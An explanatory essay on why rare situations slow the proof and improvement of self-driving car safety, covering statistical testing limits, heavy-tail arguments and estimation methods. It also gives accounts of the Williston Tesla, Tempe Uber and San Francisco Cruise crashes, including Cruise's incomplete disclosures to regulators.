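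Rare situations delay a self-driving car because the company needs an enormous amount of driving to find out how often they would cause a crash. The company also has trouble fixing how the car handles them, because it seldom meets the same situation again.

### How little a clean run shows

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of failing on every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is very nearly *e* raised to the power −*pn*, by the formula used earlier for filmed drives. Statisticians commonly reject a failure rate if it would give the car less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. The chance is 5% when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So after *n* miles without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n* per mile. The earlier estimate of Stanley's reliability used the same rule.

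| Miles without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 132 (the 2005 desert course) | One every 44 miles |
| 1,000 | One every 333 miles |
| 100,000 | One every 33,000 miles |
| 900,000 | One every 300,000 miles |

These rates are worst cases. A car with a clean record is probably better than its row suggests, but a careful company has to plan for the worst case. At 10,000 miles a year, 100,000 miles is a decade of ordinary driving. A car that crashed every 33,000 miles on average would still have a 1 in 20 chance of driving that far without a crash. It would crash about nine times as often as the average American vehicle, which has a police-reported crash roughly every 300,000 miles.

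The 3/*n* rule follows mathematically only if a car's failures are independent and equally likely on every mile. It also does not apply to a failure-free run picked from many takes.

### From 275 million miles to 215 billion

In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. It used the formula *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of miles cars must drive without a death, *C* is the required confidence and *R* is the chance of driving a mile without a death. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes *R* 99.9999989%. At 95% confidence, *n* is 275 million miles, the same figure as 3 divided by the death rate.

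Safety can be tested with less driving when the events are more common. Under the same rule, a fleet could show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do after 3.9 million miles without an injury. It could show the same for reported crashes after 1.6 million miles without one.

Even the 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance, so it would complete it without a death only one time in 20. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if some people did die.

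| What the test would establish | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The fleet's death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A truly 20% safer fleet is safer, with a 50% chance of detecting it | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The same, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | About 500 years |
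| A truly 5% safer fleet is safer, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

The distances grow so quickly because deaths vary by chance. To know a rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Small differences are even harder to detect. If the fleet is 5% safer than human drivers instead of 20% safer, the test takes about 19 times as long.

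Susan Paddock said at the time that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability", Fortune reported. She was right about deaths, since 10 million miles without one would rule out only death rates above about 27 times the human rate. Her claim was too broad for crashes, because her own study found that 1.6 million miles without one could be enough.

Waymo's fleet, now far larger than 100 cars, adds more than 4 million driverless miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 11 billion would take more than fifty years. But Waymo gets those miles by carrying passengers without safety drivers, so they came too late to help it decide whether to remove the drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Cars released early might improve faster and save more lives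 overall, but the public might react to an early crash by stopping the whole industry.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommended testing for at least three times the distance between crashes. They imagined using New York's whole fleet of 13,437 medallion taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. The test would need about 400 million miles, which would take the fleet five months.

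Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, now considers the RAND calculation dated. In a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) points out that any software update or change on the roads may invalidate the miles driven before it. Human crash rates also vary so much that it is hard to say what rate the cars have to beat, and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison. Another researcher in the same discussion agreed that the calculation's assumptions are normally wrong but still found it useful, because a claim that would fail even under ideal conditions, with nothing changing, is plainly too optimistic. That seems the right way to use RAND's figures. Most of Koopman's objections make safety harder to prove, so they don't help a company that has driven only a few million miles.

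### Two tails with the same failure rate

So far we have assumed that the car stays the same throughout the test. In practice, engineers fix what goes wrong, and how much the fixes help depends on the shape of the tail of rare situations.

In one hypothetical city, a car has trouble with 20 kinds of situation and meets each kind once every 10,000 miles. In another, a car has trouble with 100,000 kinds and meets each once every 50 million miles. Both cars have trouble every 500 miles on average, so their early test records look the same. The table shows the average distance between troubles after different amounts of driving, if engineers permanently fix each kind of trouble the first time it occurs.

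| Miles driven so far | City with 20 kinds of trouble | City with 100,000 kinds of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 miles | 500 miles |
| 10,000 | 1,360 miles | 500 miles |
| 100,000 | 11 million miles | 501 miles |
| 1 million | Practically no trouble left | 510 miles |
| 100 million | Practically no trouble left | 3,700 miles |

After a million miles, the engineers with 20 problems have almost certainly solved them all. The engineers with 100,000 problems have fixed every one they saw, about 1,980 in total. That is roughly a hundred times as many as the first group fixed, but it removes only 2% of the trouble, so they have little progress to report.

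A real city would have some common problems and many rare ones. Suppose each kind accounts for half of the problems a car encounters. The first 100,000 miles would then double the distance between problems, from 500 miles to about 1,000, and the next 900,000 would increase it by less than 2%. Someone extrapolating from the early improvement would expect the doubling to continue, even though the engineers had run out of common problems to fix. This mix of common and rare problems could also explain why Waymo's disengagement rate fell much more slowly after 2016, though harder test roads could be another reason.

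### Koopman's ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that encounters an unsafe surprise every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles, by his estimate about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the company sees each about ten times and may fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, it sees about 1% of them, and fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

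Koopman called this limit on improvement the heavy-tail ceiling. He used "heavy tail" to mean rare events whose combined risk is too large to ignore. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that such a tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The arithmetic is certain, but only evidence can show whether real roads have a tail of this shape, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

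The best reason to expect a heavy tail of rare situations is that ordinary things combine in many ways. Twenty features of a street that can each be present or absent, such as rain, a parked van or a child on the pavement, give more than a million combinations. Most need no special response, but some do. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should stop for both. It can go once the pedestrian has moved on or crossed, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign round. Every element is familiar, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is attached to the ground.

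A situation can also be rare for the software but common for people. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near construction work. Koopman therefore applies the term "edge case", which the industry usually uses for unusual situations, to anything the training data under-represents, even if people meet it often.

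Other kinds of software have also had many rare faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. But a long list of rare faults does not by itself create a ceiling. One bug that causes a failure every five years causes as many failures as a thousand 5,000-year bugs, so a company with both should focus on the common one first. Koopman's argument holds only if rare situations are so numerous that together they still cause too many crashes, and anecdotes about strange events on the road are not enough to confirm that.

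### Estimating what nobody has met yet

Engineers can partly measure how likely a car is to meet a kind of situation it has not met before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good needed to estimate a similar chance when they worked on German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is estimated as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

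If the observations could have come in any order, each was equally likely to come last. The last observation was new if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, so the share of observations that are the only one of their kind estimates the chance that the last one was new. The next observation probably has about the same chance of being new.

The method easily distinguishes the two imaginary cities, even though the cars fail at the same rate in both. After 100,000 miles without any fixes, each car would have had trouble about 200 times. In the city with 20 kinds of trouble, engineers would have seen each kind about ten times and would almost certainly have seen no kind exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next trouble is new would be zero. In the other city, all 200 troubles would probably be different, so the estimate would be 100%. A company that fixes problems as it goes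 can do the same calculation if it keeps recording the situations its software has learned to handle.

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, recommends a simpler version of the idea, which is to track how often the car meets something its engineers had not anticipated. Counting disengagements doesn't measure this, because many of them come from ordinary bugs in functions the engineers had thought of. If surprises still come every hour in testing, passengers should expect them about as often.

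Good and Turing's estimate has a firm mathematical basis, but it is weakest when surprises are very rare, which is when car companies need it most. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can reliably keep the percentage error in the unseen probability small for every possible pattern of rare events. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) calculates the estimator's largest average squared error for a given number of observations and kinds, but even a small absolute error can matter. An error of one in 10,000 is trivial if the true chance of a surprise is 10%, but it is 100 times the true chance if that is one in a million. The estimate also treats harmless and fatal surprises alike, and it depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. If they count every flooded road as the same kind, they will see far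 fewer kinds that occur only once than if they distinguish floods by depth.

Companies also want to check the estimate as they test and stop when it looks good, which tempts them to stop when it looks good only by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) designed an upper limit that stays valid whenever testers stop. They tried it on records of AI coding agents, where it gave tighter limits than simpler methods based on Good and Turing's. They also explain why testers have to judge from what they find whether they have run enough tests. Nobody can choose a sufficient number in advance, because for any number, some tail is heavy enough to leave almost all the failures unseen, as in the city with 100,000 kinds of trouble.

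One example of a situation may not be enough to train software to handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that have occurred fewer times than a chosen minimum. If a vision system needs 50 examples of a kind of vehicle before engineers trust it, the relevant figure is how often cars will meet kinds of vehicle with fewer than 50 examples in the data.

### The curse of rarity

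Rare situations are also hard to learn from after a fleet has recorded them. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng of the University of Michigan argue that most driving data contain almost no information about the events that matter for safety, a problem they call the curse of rarity.

A neural network learns in small steps. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates what change to the network would improve its score on each example, then applies the average of those changes. Suppose one example in a million is critical, such as a crash or a near miss. In Liu and Feng's model, the other examples contribute nothing on average to making the car safer. But each still changes the network slightly in a random direction, and together these random changes can outweigh the useful one.

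Liu and Feng prove that training a network on only the critical examples would leave the average change to its settings the same and reduce the variance of that change by a factor of at least a million. A company using all the data would need at least a million times as many examples to estimate the average change as precisely. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples change the settings by about the same amount, which Liu and Feng think is most plausible early in training, when the settings are still largely random. If a crash changes them more than ordinary driving does, as one might expect, the company would need fewer extra examples.

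Developers could train the network on critical examples alone, but they would have to identify them first. The examples must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can learn how to avoid a crash. Even in a recording of a crash, the network may learn nothing about safety from the minutes before anything went wrong.

Rare dangers are also hard to detect without raising many false alarms. If one scene in a million is dangerous, software that identifies every dangerous scene but raises a false alarm in one harmless scene in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. A car that braked for all of them would be unbearable to ride in and might cause crashes. Making the software less sensitive reduces the false alarms, but it may then miss real dangers.

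Liu and Feng's larger claim, that rare events in complicated surroundings are the "root cause" of the industry's safety problem, is a judgement rather than a proven result like the theorem about variance. It fits the evidence about why safe driving is hard to learn and to prove, but safety was not the companies' only problem. They also had to cut costs, get permission and run a taxi business.

### The march of nines

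Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo gave him a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove so perfectly that he thought the technology was very close. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, he explains the delay since then as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached its first nine. Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting to 99.9%. During his five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines".

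His rule gives a rough idea of how long a company might have to wait if its car completes 90% of ten-mile trips without a failure, which is one nine. To fail no more often than the average American vehicle has a police-reported crash, the car could fail on only one trip in 30,000, or about four and a half nines. At Tesla's pace of two or three nines in five years, gaining the other three and a half would take six to nine years. Matching the death rate for human driving would require about seven nines, which would take 10 to 15 years from the same start. These figures treat every failure as a crash or a death, so they are too pessimistic about any particular car. But they show how a company could improve tenfold every two years and still miss a five-year deadline.

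The march of nines is a rule of thumb that Karpathy drew from experience, and nobody has shown that each nine takes the same amount of work. It does in each of the imaginary cities, where a tenfold improvement always takes about 23,000 miles in one and 115 million in the other. But the rule may be optimistic if the tail is heavy. If a city had ten kinds of trouble that occurred every 1,000 miles, ten more that occurred every 10,000, another ten every 100,000 and so on, each nine would take about ten times as many miles as the one before. The work could stay constant only if the fleet grew tenfold each time or the engineers found a better way to learn than waiting for trouble.

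He also says that the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failures have serious consequences. A company can sell a film recommendation system that is right 90% of the time, because a bad recommendation is only a minor nuisance, but a driverless taxi company can't sell rides at that level of reliability.

### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Companies can simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them to turn up on the road. By 2018 Waymo was simulating 10 million miles a day, enough to cover RAND's 275 million in four weeks and 11 billion in about three years. But simulated miles count toward those totals only if surprises occur in the simulation as they do on the road, and a simulator contains only what its builders put there. Koopman makes the same objection in his 2018 slides to private test tracks, which, like simulators, test "things you have thought of".

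Simulation can still greatly speed up the search for known kinds of danger. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) tries to estimate how often a measure of safety falls below an acceptable level in normal traffic. It does not try to prove that software always behaves correctly, because people cannot always agree on what that means. They might disagree, for example, about whether a car should run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry.

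One way to do this is importance sampling, in which engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correct for the change. If they make other drivers swerve 1,000 times as often as in reality, they count each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash. They get the same average answer from far fewer simulated miles. But Liu and Feng point out that the estimate can become exponentially less precise as the number of variables grows. Most tests of this kind have therefore covered short scenes with few other road users, not a whole trip across a city.

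Engineers can also test a list of difficult scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a bus, at various speeds and in various kinds of weather. This costs much less than driving until such situations occur by chance. Zhao and colleagues identify several weaknesses in this method. There are too many combinations to test them all, and nobody has a good rule for when to stop. A car that passes every scenario on the list still has an unknown chance of crashing, since the list does not show how often each scenario occurs. When the tests are run in a simulator, there is also no rigorous way to judge how much confidence its realism justifies in the car's performance on the road.

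A search for hard scenarios may lead engineers to fix the wrong problems. If it finds a hundred bugs that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years, fixing all of them prevents only one failure every 50 years. Ordinary driving would be more likely to expose a bug that causes a failure every five years. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. They propose weighting each scenario by how often it occurs in service, so that engineers can use the results to estimate risk. But engineers would then need to know how often rare scenarios occur, which takes a lot of driving to find out.

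Companies increasingly use real failures to decide what to simulate. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two of the company's tools, Meteor and Genario, which use AI to find rare failures and turn them into targeted training. This should help most with situations that a fleet has already encountered. In the city with 100,000 kinds of trouble, a fleet would have encountered 2% of them after a million miles.

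### Software that generalises

People can apply one experience to different situations, whereas the example of the two cities is based on the assumption that every kind of trouble needs its own fix. Someone who has once driven into a deep puddle will be careful at the next flooded road, even if it looks nothing like the first. Liu and Feng note that learners typically train for less than 100 hours, so rarity does not stop every kind of driver from learning.

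Software with some of this ability would avoid much of Koopman's ceiling. If the 100,000 kinds of trouble belonged to 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member of a family fixed the rest, a car would meet a member of each family every 500,000 miles on average. A million miles of driving would then remove about 86% of the trouble instead of 2%. There would be just as many rare situations, but most would resemble ones already fixed.

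Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, put a version of this argument to Karpathy. He suggested that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic vision and common sense themselves, whereas a modern model can already make some sense of a person waving at traffic without being trained on that case. Karpathy agreed that the models generalise better but said they were still fallible, and that he did not know how much they provided "for free".

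Koopman is more sceptical. He says machine learning has no common sense, and that training does not always fix the problem it targets. He suspects this is because of end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn camera images into driving without separate, hand-designed stages. Engineers can get sophisticated behaviour from such a network with less work, but may struggle to find the data that will correct a particular fault. Koopman calls this speculation, and end-to-end learning could instead make faults easier to correct, because a network that learns everything together is more likely to apply what it learns in one situation to another.

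The most important uncertainty in any forecast based on the long tail is how well new models generalise. If they can handle most surprises as variations on something familiar, a company can expect rapid improvement from the same number of miles. Engineers could test this by keeping some rare situations out of the training data and measuring how often the car handles them, because a high score on situations it has already practised would not show whether it can handle new ones.

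### Stopping when unsure

A driverless car can deal with a strange object it does not understand, as long as it recognises the problem and slows down, stops or asks a person for help. This turns a dangerous failure into a delay. In the two-cities example, a car that has trouble every 500 miles and recognises 99% of its troubles in time will miss one only every 50,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would then make about 8,000 requests for help a week, or 47 an hour. A modest team could answer those if each took a few minutes.

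Koopman regards remote assistance as "the unlikely hero" of the long tail and thinks companies adopted it because they could not train their software to handle every rare case. He doubts that driverless taxis could manage without it outside very restricted conditions. Remote assistance helps to explain how driverless services could open while the long tail remained, since the software only had to handle common situations and recognise most of the others.

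Recognizing when to request help is still difficult for a self-driving car. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, which is when they most need help. A system that has learned to treat anything yellow as a road sign may classify a person in a yellow raincoat as a sign with high confidence, and so not request help. If engineers make the car more cautious, it will request help with many things it could have handled. Even one missed problem every 50,000 miles would be too many if each caused a crash, since the average American vehicle travels about six times as far between police-reported crashes.

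The remote worker then has to understand the scene, which may take tens of seconds of watching, and still have enough time and control to do something useful. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian lying near a car. The live picture alone might not show whether the person tripped or was hit a moment earlier. If the worker misreads a traffic light that the car could not read either, nothing else is likely to catch the mistake.

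Stopping is not always safe, because a stationary car can block a fire engine or sit in the path of a train. Requests for help can also come in bursts rather than at a steady 47 an hour. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo taxis stalled in the San Francisco power cut. A team large enough for the average hour would have little chance of answering that many cars in ten minutes.

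## Which rare situations have self-driving cars mishandled on public roads?

Some of the worst failures of self-driving cars on public roads involved rare situations. In San Francisco in 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. But two of the best-known deaths happened in situations that human drivers deal with every day. A truck turned across a highway in Florida in 2016, and a woman walked across a street in Arizona in 2018. These deaths suggest that rare situations may not be the main obstacle to driverless cars.

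### The truck at Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on and the car was doing 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across its lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer and went underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found no record that the software had detected the truck. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car did not slow down, sound a collision warning or apply its emergency brakes.

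Tesla had not designed the system for this situation. Its collision warning and emergency braking were designed to respond to slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their own emergency braking, and none had designed it to respond to crossing vehicles in any model up to 2016. NHTSA also tested a Model S on a track, where it avoided most rear-end crashes but did not respond effectively to vehicles crossing its path. The regulator closed its investigation without finding a defect, because the system had worked as designed.

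The driver was responsible for spotting the truck, as with any Level 2 system. He could have seen it for up to 10.4 seconds, but he neither braked nor steered. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and followed six of them with a chime. Each time he touched the wheel, the warning sequence restarted, so he could keep driving mostly hands-free indefinitely.

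Tesla told owners in its manual to use the steering function only on highways with entry and exit ramps. This was a suitable operational design domain, but the car did not enforce it. Side roads joined the highway at Williston directly, yet the software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver ignore the road for so long.

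In September 2016 Tesla made its cars warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle, whereas previously it could take up to five. A driver who triggered three warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until the next restart. These changes made it harder for drivers to stop paying attention, but they did not improve the car's ability to detect a crossing truck.

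On 1 March 2019, another Tesla using driver assistance, a Model 3, hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, as described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Trucks routinely cross American highways, and Tesla must have known about the danger after the Williston crash.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had much better sensors than the Tesla, including a laser scanner and radar that covered every direction. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was driving itself at about 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, where there was no crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her but did not identify her as crossing its path until 1.2 seconds before impact. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with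 a self-driving car.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classed her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
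| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. After most changes, it therefore treated Herzberg, who was still walking, as a stationary object that had just appeared. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

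At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and that plan no longer worked. This counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed harder or more sudden braking than a set limit. Uber had designed the software to hold off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human took over. The software did not alert the human during that second.

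Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. The trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers makes rare dangers hard to detect, and Uber dealt with it by relying on the person in the driver's seat. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, and the alert for Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before impact.

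The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph, assuming the brakes took full effect at once. She might still have died, but people are far more likely to survive being hit at that speed.

Uber's converted Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path across the road. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

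### The person in the driver's seat

The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log contained no record of this, and her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

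An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When the police repeated the approach a few nights later, the officer driving could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away, or nearly ten seconds of driving at 45 mph. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for not guarding against automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a machine to stop paying attention.

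Uber had good reason to expect the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones in the car, even though it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars and that a new tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person. Some employees warned managers that someone working alone would find it harder to stay alert, according to a New York Times report summarised in Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*. A spokesperson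 replied that the second employee was there to collect feedback, not for safety. Even so, a second employee would probably have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

### Thirteen miles and a planned ride

Uber's cars were also much less capable than those of its main rivals. The Times reported that they had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles, and that in the months before the crash they were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention. Companies count interventions too differently for a fair comparison with Waymo's figure of about 5,600 miles in California, but Uber's target was still low.

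Uber had other warnings. In December 2016, people saw its cars running red lights in San Francisco. The company blamed one of its human drivers, but *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) recounts that the software later turned out to be at fault. Days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, who ran operations for Uber's self-driving trucks, reportedly told senior managers in an email, later leaked and quoted in Fortune (2018), that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February and that the cars should not be hitting something every 15,000 miles.

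Miller's description is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list only 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them. But those records cover only the times when the software was driving, so Miller may have included damage that happened under human control.

Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit and planned to ride in one of its cars that April. Managers were eager to impress him, according to a 2018 Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. In November 2017, a product team set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

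In their email, Uber's engineers gave safety as the reason for disabling the brakes, arguing that a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers. That fits what Uber told the NTSB about false alarms. Some employees suspected that the aim was to give the boss a smooth ride, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that. They were relying mainly on the timing and on what they knew of the unit's managers. Some of their colleagues blamed poor communication between teams instead.

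Smoothness was a bad measure of progress for this car. A car that brakes for the shadow of a tree branch is unpleasant to ride in, and engineers can make it more comfortable either by training it to recognise shadows or by making it less likely to brake. The passenger would not have been able to tell which they had done. Khosrowshahi never took the ride. Uber had cancelled his visit by the end of the week of the crash, but said the crash was not the reason.

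Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, the software kept an object's earlier positions after changing its label, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked immediately in an emergency, even if it could only make the collision less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two people. Uber tested at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

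None of these changes required Uber to collect examples of rare situations. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, yet the company had not designed its software to expect jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* calls the technical side of the crash "a cascade of poor design decisions", which is a better description than bad luck with a rare situation.

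### Under a Cruise taxi

A much more unusual crash ended Cruise's driverless service in California. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, according to prosecutors cited by Local News Matters (2024). She survived with serious injuries.

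Cruise explained that the taxi moved because its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. Clearing the lane makes sense after a minor bump on the side, but here it made the woman's injuries worse. A human driver who had just seen somebody disappear beneath the bonnet would have known that she was probably still there.

Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, and few engineers would have thought to test for a pedestrian thrown sideways into the car's path by another car. The dragging was easier to foresee. People can end up under a car in many ways, and engineers could have required the car to check for a person underneath before it moved, and to stay still if it found one, however the person got there.

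Remote assistance did not prevent the dragging either. Fortune (2024) reported that an internal investigation reconstructed nearly every other detail of the crash but could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how the company had dealt with officials afterwards. The firm based its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, on interviews with 88 people and more than 205,000 documents. It found that before Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings.

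None of them mentioned it in those meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let the "video speak for itself", assuming officials would ask about anything that concerned them. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended just before the taxi hit the woman. Like the films of 2016, that version was accurate but left out what viewers most needed to know.

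Quinn Emanuel found no plan to hide the dragging, but concluded that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early reports that their car had caused the first collision. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, and employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Quinn Emanuel still criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

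The DMV's account was harsher. When it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, the DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which version the DMV had seen. The firm was working for the two companies and interviewed no officials, so its more charitable account deserves some caution.

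Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse, since a bad connection could not have affected them. In November 2024 the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms (Claims Journal (2024)). NHTSA had separately fined it $1.5 million for leaving out details of the crash, the radio station KSFO reported.

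Cruise recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a collision, replaced its senior managers and cut many jobs. If it had explained the dragging on the first morning, the software fault might have delayed it by only a few weeks for repairs. Regulators rely partly on what companies tell them when deciding whether to allow driverless cars, and by late October the DMV no longer trusted Cruise to tell it everything.

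### When every car has the same problem

Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic lights, but during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, so many cars encountered them at once that their requests for human confirmation overwhelmed the remote staff.

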